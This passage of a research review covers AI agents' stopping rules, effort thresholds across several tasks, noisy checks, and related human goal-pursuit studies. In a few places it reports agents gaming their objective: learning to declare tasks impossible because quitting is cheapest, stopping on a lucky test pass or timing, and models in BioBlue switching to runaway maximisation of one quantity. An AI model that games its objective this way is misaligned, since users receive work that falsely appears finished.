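Lin and colleagues built a stopping rule from their replayed runs. It ends a run the first time the model declares the task impossible. Depending on the model, the rule would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also had the most false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 declared tasks impossible less often, so the rule would have stopped only 62 of its 169 failed runs.

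Whether this is a good trade depends on what else the saved effort could achieve. Suppose that 60 of 100 equally long runs succeed, and the rule halves the length of the 40 failures but loses three successes. That leaves 57 successes for the effort of 80 full runs, or 0.71 successes per full run of effort instead of 0.60. The rule would help a user with other tasks waiting, but not one who needs this task done.

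The rule changes only when the agent stops. The model already had enough information to declare the task impossible when asked, and the program acts on that answer. However, the researchers calculated the savings from recorded runs and left out the tokens needed to ask the question at every step. In short runs, such as the search tasks, the rule saved almost nothing because the warning rarely came before the run ended.

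Training can improve the warnings. On the box-pushing puzzles, training a small model on examples of correct estimates raised its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning without these examples failed, with the model either declaring every task impossible or giving answers in an invalid format. An agent trained to save effort could also learn to declare tasks impossible, because giving up at once takes the least effort. Training on one kind of task also carried over poorly to others, so a warning that works on puzzles may not work on software.

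### Restarting from a written summary

Lu and colleagues also had a stronger agent take over after a weaker one quit, which improved the results within the same total number of steps. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on tasks where an agent has to make a program faster. After the first session stopped, the agent wrote a summary of what it had tried, the speed it had measured each time, which changes had helped, and what might still be worth trying. A new session then continued from the improved program and the summary.

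The pilot covered two tasks and two agents, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. After each first session, either the same agent or the other one continued the work in a second session. The second session improved the result in all eight sequences, by factors ranging from 1.02 to 2.48, so the first sessions had stopped while further improvement was possible.

The restart might have helped in several ways. The summary gave the agent an organised account of its earlier progress, and having less to read may have made it easier to think of new approaches. The restart may also have changed what counted as good enough. If an agent accepts any speedup over the program it receives, then in the second session it must improve on the first session's result, which is now its starting point. Alternatively, the extra time alone may explain the improvement.

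The pilot can't separate these explanations because the second session added to the budget and there was no comparison group. Cui and colleagues suggest comparing the second session with a longer first session, a restart without the summary, and a restart from the original program, all with equal budgets. If a restart without the summary worked just as well, the gain probably wouldn't be due to better knowledge of earlier progress.

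## How does stopping at a threshold affect reliability across several tasks?

An agent with one time budget for several tasks can use the time it saves on one task for the others. If it stops working on each task once the result is good enough, its chance of meeting every criterion in one run (joint success) can more than double. But each result it accepts early may be wrong, and with enough tasks at least one probably will be. Whether a threshold helps depends on how high it is relative to the number of tasks and how well the agent can tell when a result meets it.

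### Three tasks in six hours

Suppose an agent has six hours for three independent tasks. After e hours of work on a task, the result is correct with probability 1 − exp(−ae), where a is 2 for the easy task, 1 for the medium one and 0.5 for the hard one. The agent knows these numbers but can't see whether a result is correct, so it has to decide in advance how long to work on each task. The chance that all three results are correct is the product of the three probabilities.

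| Plan | Hours (easy, medium, hard) | Chance of success on each | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most time on the easy task | 4, 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.63, 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Stop each task at 0.8 | 0.80, 1.61, 3.22 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Equal split | 2, 2, 2 | 0.98, 0.86, 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Best split | 1.28, 1.95, 2.77 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.75 | 0.59 |

In the first plan, the agent acts like a maximiser on the easy task. The first hour takes that task to 0.86 and the other three add only 0.14, while the hard task gets far too little time. Stopping every task at 0.8 doubles the chance that all the tasks succeed. The equal split does slightly better than the threshold plan, even though it leaves the hard task at 0.63, because it uses all six hours while the threshold plan leaves 0.37 hours (22 minutes) unused.

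Those 22 minutes would help most on the easy task, raising joint success to 0.58, compared with only 0.53 if spent on the hard task. Although all three tasks are at 0.8, the easy one still improves four times as fast as the hard one. In the best split, an extra minute would raise each task's chance of success by the same percentage, so the easy task would stop at a higher chance of success than the hard one. A single threshold can't do that, but the loss is small. A threshold of 0.82, the highest that fits into six hours, gives joint success of 0.55.

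Setting the threshold too high lowers joint success more. An agent that works from easy to hard and requires 0.95 on each task has only 1.5 hours left for the hard one, and its joint success is 0.48. If it requires 0.99, it runs out of time on the medium task and never starts the hard one, so joint success is impossible. If it starts with the hard task, reaching even 0.95 takes almost all of the six hours.

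The agent does much better if it can see when a result is correct. With a reliable verifier, it can work on each task until the result passes and then move on. The same formula describes a task that the agent has a constant chance of solving at any moment. Under that assumption, the three tasks together take 3.5 hours on average, and the agent has a 0.87 chance of finishing them within six hours, compared with 0.59 for the best fixed split. An agent on a fixed plan keeps working on tasks it has already solved and abandons others that it could have finished in that time. Satisficing on a visible criterion is therefore the right policy when success requires solving every task.

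Termination lag reduces this advantage. If the agent keeps working for half an hour after each success, its joint success falls from 0.87 to 0.79, and with an hour's lag it falls to 0.68. The extra work can also damage a finished result, as happened to some agents in *INFERENCEBENCH*.

### A standard that rises with the number of tasks

A standard that is high enough for a single task may be too low when an agent has to complete several. If an agent completes each of ten independent tasks with probability 0.95, it completes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To complete all ten with probability 0.95, it needs a success rate of about 0.995 on each task, which is a tenfold cut in its failure rate. The same arithmetic explains part of the decline on PushBench at larger targets.

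The extra effort may be manageable. With a = 1, reaching 0.95 takes 3.0 hours per task and reaching 0.995 takes 5.3, so ten tasks need 53 hours instead of 30. With 100 tasks, the agent would need 7.6 hours on each for the same overall reliability. Effort per task grows much more slowly than the number of tasks, but only if more work keeps finding the remaining errors.

Real tasks are rarely independent. An agent may misread one of the user's conventions and make the same mistake in all ten tasks. If each task has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed ranges from 0.50, if no two failures ever coincide, to 0.95, if failures always coincide. The tasks in one run usually share a model, a set of tools and often a codebase, so failures will probably coincide more often than they would by chance, and the 0.60 calculated for independent tasks may be somewhat too low.

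Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, apply the same reasoning to the steps of a single task. They ask which language model an agent should use when one failed step makes the whole task fail and failed attempts still use energy. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. If the agent repeats failed tasks until they succeed, the weaker model needs about 2.8 attempts on average and the stronger one about 1.2.

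The energy per completed task is the energy of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose the weaker model uses a tenth as much energy per step. At 20 steps, it still uses only about a quarter as much per completed task. The two models are equal at a length of

L = ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 56 steps

and beyond that, the weaker model uses more. The number 10 in the formula is the ratio of energy per step, so the crossover comes later when the weaker model is cheaper, and earlier when the gap in reliability is wider.

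For tasks with graded results, Siraj and Barbati let the user set a *quality floor*. An attempt succeeds if its quality reaches the floor, and quality above the floor adds no value. They identify this rule with Simon's satisficing. Raising the floor makes every model fail more often. They expect it to hurt weaker models more, so that the stronger model becomes the better choice on shorter tasks. If the user does value quality above the floor, Siraj and Barbati treat that as a separate aim and call the extra energy, money and time the *price of quality*.

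The user can also set a required chance of completion. If a task must succeed with probability 0.9 and the agent may try three times, each attempt only has to succeed with probability 0.54. If the agent gets only one attempt, because the action is an irreversible payment, that attempt must succeed with probability 0.9. A model that is 95% reliable per step can then take at most two steps, and one that is 99% reliable can take at most ten.

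Siraj and Barbati ran a pilot with 15 openly available models on two artificial tasks of up to 150 steps. In the first, the model kept a running total of a customer's order, and in the second, it had to make the correct tool call at each step while tracking several orders. The most reliable model made about one error in 2,000 steps on the first task, but one in 80 on the second. Only six of the 15 models completed any tool-calling task of 50 steps. When a model had one attempt and needed a 0.9 chance of success, none could handle more than about nine tool-calling steps. Siraj and Barbati conclude that such a task needs redesigning, for example by asking a person to confirm each irreversible change.

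Energy use also changed with task length as Siraj and Barbati predicted. On 20-step order tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters used about a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. On 100-step tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. The formula's estimate of the crossover fell within the observed range of uncertainty in 72 of 88 cases. However, they estimated the models' reliability from the same runs they used to check the formula, so they haven't yet tested it on new data. A constant error rate also fit some mid-sized models badly, because their errors came later than it implies.

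The pilot counted a task as failed after any wrong step, but a real agent can often notice and correct a mistake. The pilot also didn't test the quality floor, because every step had one correct answer. The arithmetic is still a useful warning about thresholds for intermediate steps, because an agent that accepts each part of a long task at 95% confidence can usually fail the task as a whole.

### Stopping on a noisy check

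Retries help only if the agent can tell that an attempt has failed. Suppose an agent writes a program that passes a test 60% of the time, because the result depends on how quickly a network responds. If the agent runs the test up to five times and stops at the first pass, it will see a pass with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99. But the program is no better, so it will still pass a fresh test only 60% of the time. With three such programs, the agent will see all three pass in 97% of runs, but if each is then tested once more, all three will pass in only 22%.

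A pass is still some evidence if the agent's solutions vary in quality. Suppose half of them pass 90% of the time and the other half 30%. The table shows how often accepted solutions pass a fresh test.

| The agent accepts a solution if it | Chance of passing a fresh test |
|---|---|
| Exists, without testing | 60% |
| Passes at least once in five tries | 63% |
| Passes on the first try | 75% |
| Passes three times in a row | 88% |

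If a solution gets five tries to pass, the test barely separates good solutions from bad ones, because even bad solutions usually pass at least once. Requiring three passes in a row filters out most bad solutions, but the agent then has to replace them, which leaves less time for its other tasks.

The same problem affects measured scores. If a program takes 10.4 seconds on average and its timings vary by about half a second, the fastest of five timings will typically be about 9.8. An agent trying to get the program under 10 seconds might stop when it sees that timing, although the program is still too slow on average. The agent should choose the number of timings in advance and use their average, or time the finished program again and ignore the timings that made it stop.

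Noise also matters when an agent repeats the same task. Siraj and Barbati point to τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that measures how often an agent succeeds in every one of several trials. An agent that solves each task 60% of the time will solve a given task at least once in five runs 99% of the time, but in all five runs only 8% of the time. Another agent may always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest. It has the same average success rate, but it solves 60% of tasks at least once and the same 60% every time.

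Stopping at the first pass is enough when a user needs one working result that they can check and keep, such as a proof or a file, but not when they will run the agent's program every night. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more, with 95% confidence, takes 59 independent passes in a row. Few agents could run that many tests on every task, so finding and removing the source of the noise would often be better than testing more.

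Even a check that always gives the same verdict can poorly predict whether work meets the real criterion. Yang and colleagues found a 30% failure rate after visible tests passed. If three independent tasks each failed at that rate, all three would be correct only 34% of the time.

### How people divide effort between goals

These calculations show how an agent should spend its time, but agents may not spend it that way. To test whether meeting one criterion frees effort for other tasks, a study has to record when the agent meets the criterion and where its effort goes next. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough, because accuracy could also fall with more tasks if the agent confuses them or runs out of capacity.

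Schmidt and DeShon (2007), in *What to Do?*, found that people dividing their time between competing goals gave more time to a goal the further they were from reaching it. When the rewards were equal, they favoured whichever goal was furthest from completion. When only one goal carried a reward, they responded mostly to their progress on that goal. A goal framed as avoiding something had more influence than one framed as achieving something.

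A person following this rule should leave a goal after reaching it, since the remaining distance is zero. But the finding is about how people respond to distance in general, so it doesn't by itself show what they do after reaching a goal.

This tendency reverses late in a session. A computer model in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (Vancouver and colleagues, 2010) reproduces Schmidt and DeShon's results, including the reversal. The simulated people spend more time on the goal that is further away at first, but more on the nearer one towards the end.

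The three-task example shows when such a reversal makes sense. With one hour instead of six, an agent that wants to complete as many tasks as possible should split the hour between the easy and medium tasks and ignore the hard one. It will complete about one task on average. An agent that must complete all three still has to work on the hard task, although its best chance of completing them all is only about 2%. With six hours, the two aims lead to almost the same split. Whether it is sensible for an agent to drop a hard task near a deadline therefore depends on whether the user wants any of the tasks or needs all of them.

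In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) compared people's choices with the best possible ones. Twenty participants each had two goals, such as collecting ten blue points and ten green points, within a limited number of decisions. Each decision gave priority to one colour, with an 80% chance of helping with that colour and a 20% chance of helping with the other. Participants earned 3 pence for each goal they reached or, in another version, lost 3 pence for each one they failed.

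The researchers calculated the best choice by working backwards from the last decision. When both goals are easy to reach, a participant should usually work on the one further behind, since the other will probably make some progress anyway. When reaching both is unlikely, the participant should secure the one further ahead. People chose the goal that was further behind about 45% of the time when goals were framed as gains, which was less often than was optimal, and about 65% of the time when goals were framed as losses, which was slightly more often than was optimal.

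People therefore tended to secure one success when they had something to gain, and to gamble on avoiding both failures when they had something to lose. But Ballard and colleagues excluded every decision made after a participant had reached or failed at least one goal, as well as decisions made when the two scores were equal. The study therefore measures how people prioritise unfinished goals, but not whether they keep adding points to a goal they have already reached or shift their effort to the other one.

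Two other studies suggest that people don't simply attend to whichever goal is furthest behind. In four experiments, *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines* found that people generally gave priority to the goal with the nearer deadline, contrary to existing theory, and that distance from the goal had only a weak effect. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) proposes that people may work harder, coast, abandon a goal or switch to another, depending on how close they are to the goal and how their progress makes them feel. Coasting is the closest of these to satisficing, but people who are doing well can coast before they reach the goal, which could lower joint success instead of raising it.

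### Training one agent on many games

Earlier work in reinforcement learning used target scores to divide training time among tasks. In *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling* (2017), Sharma, Hegde and colleagues trained a single neural network to play between 6 and 21 Atari games. The simplest method picked the next game at random. Their alternative gave each game a target score from published results and trained more often on games where the network was further below its target.

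For each game, the program calculates the shortfall as a fraction of the target:

m = (target − current score) / target

It then chooses a game with probability proportional to exp(m/τ), where τ determines how strongly training concentrates on the games where the network is weakest. Suppose the network is at 100%, 50% and 10% of its targets on three games. The shortfalls m are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and with τ set to 0.5, the games get 10%, 28% and 62% of the training. If the network improves to 150% of the target on its best game, that game's share falls to about 4%.

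Reaching a target reduces training on a game but doesn't end it. The continued training can be useful because a network that stops practising a game may lose the skill while it learns others. A coding agent doesn't have this problem in the same form, since a finished program stays the same unless somebody changes it.

Sharma and colleagues also changed how they scored the network. With an ordinary average, a very high score on one game can make up for failures on the rest. For example, a network that scores six times the target on one of six games and nothing on the other five averages 1, the same as a network that meets all six targets. They therefore capped each game's score at its target, which reduces the first network's average to 0.17. Like a success criterion, the cap gives no credit for exceeding the target, but the average still gives partial credit for scores below it.

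On the six games that the researchers used to tune their methods, the network reached 0.80 on this measure, compared with 0.32 when the program chose games at random. On 21 games, the scores were 0.61 and 0.31. A version that learned how to choose the next game reached 0.65. Moving effort towards unmet targets can therefore greatly improve a network's overall performance when it has many games to learn.

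The researchers' rule reallocates training time between games based on the network's progress towards a target, even after the network reaches it. A language-model agent would instead have to divide its effort between tasks during a run. The results show that such a rule can work, but not that a learned agent would follow one by itself.

### Several questions in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 34 language models, all now old, on answering several questions in one response. They took seven existing sets of mathematics, science and programming questions and put 2 to 12 questions in each prompt, depending on their difficulty. Each question appeared once in every position, so the later questions were no harder on average than the earlier ones.

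Putting several easy questions in one prompt made little difference to the stronger models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems was 96.2% with either one question or several per prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 81.7% with one question per prompt to 52.5% with two to five. The accuracy of a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 54.2% to 16.5% on the same problems.

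These figures are averages per question, so they understate the effect on the chance of answering every question in a set correctly. If errors are independent, a model with 81.7% accuracy per question gets three out of three right 54% of the time, compared with 14% for a model with 52.5% accuracy.

The models generally did better on questions near the start of the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 often failed by leaving questions out, sometimes answering only the first, although the instructions asked for answers to all of them one by one. Weaker models tended to spend too many tokens on the first question, while models that handled several questions well used fewer tokens on it when others followed. Accuracy was also higher when easy questions came before hard ones. This fits the three-task example, where an agent that starts with the hard task and sets too high a threshold for it has no time left for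 the others.

Running out of tokens doesn't explain most of this. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, and models often made mistakes in responses well below the limit. Pan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning about earlier questions may also interfere with later ones.

Models trained to reason briefly were more accurate when given several problems at once. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.2% on a set of mathematics problems when it answered them one at a time, compared with 93.0% for the original model. With nine problems per prompt, it scored 66.0% and the original model scored 49.4%. A lower evidence threshold could explain this, but the shorter reasoning might also have helped by leaving less text to distract the model.

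REST shows that performance drops under load, but it does not show that models reallocate effort after meeting a criterion. The models received no feedback on whether an answer was correct, so they had no visible criterion for stopping. They could have used fewer tokens on the first question because of a plan made at the start, based on the number of questions. A modified version could test reallocation by letting the model submit each answer to a verifier. If the model moved on as soon as an answer passed, then used more tokens on later questions and got more of them right, the threshold would be helping.

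### Keeping several quantities within bounds

Some tasks have a target that an agent should reach but not exceed. An animal needs both food and water, for example, and once it has eaten enough, eating more does nothing for its thirst and may do harm. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models over many steps in simple simulations based on this idea. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities close to a target. In others, it had to balance goals whose value rose without limit but with diminishing returns.

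The reported failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, which keeps increasing one quantity regardless of what happens to the others. The models often managed the task well at first, then switched to increasing a single quantity and usually didn't recover. This happened long before the record filled the models' context, so they had not run out of context.

BioBlue comes closer than REST to measuring what happens after a criterion is met. The model can see when a quantity has reached its target, and its next actions show whether it turns to another quantity or keeps adding to the same one. Continuing to add is the opposite of satisficing, and it is worse than ordinary termination lag because overshooting the target undoes a result that was already good enough.

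An agent that must keep a quantity near a target has to keep returning to it, whereas a coding agent can leave a correct program alone. A model might fail at this kind of balancing because it starts repeating its earlier actions, yet still move on promptly when a verifier marks a task complete.
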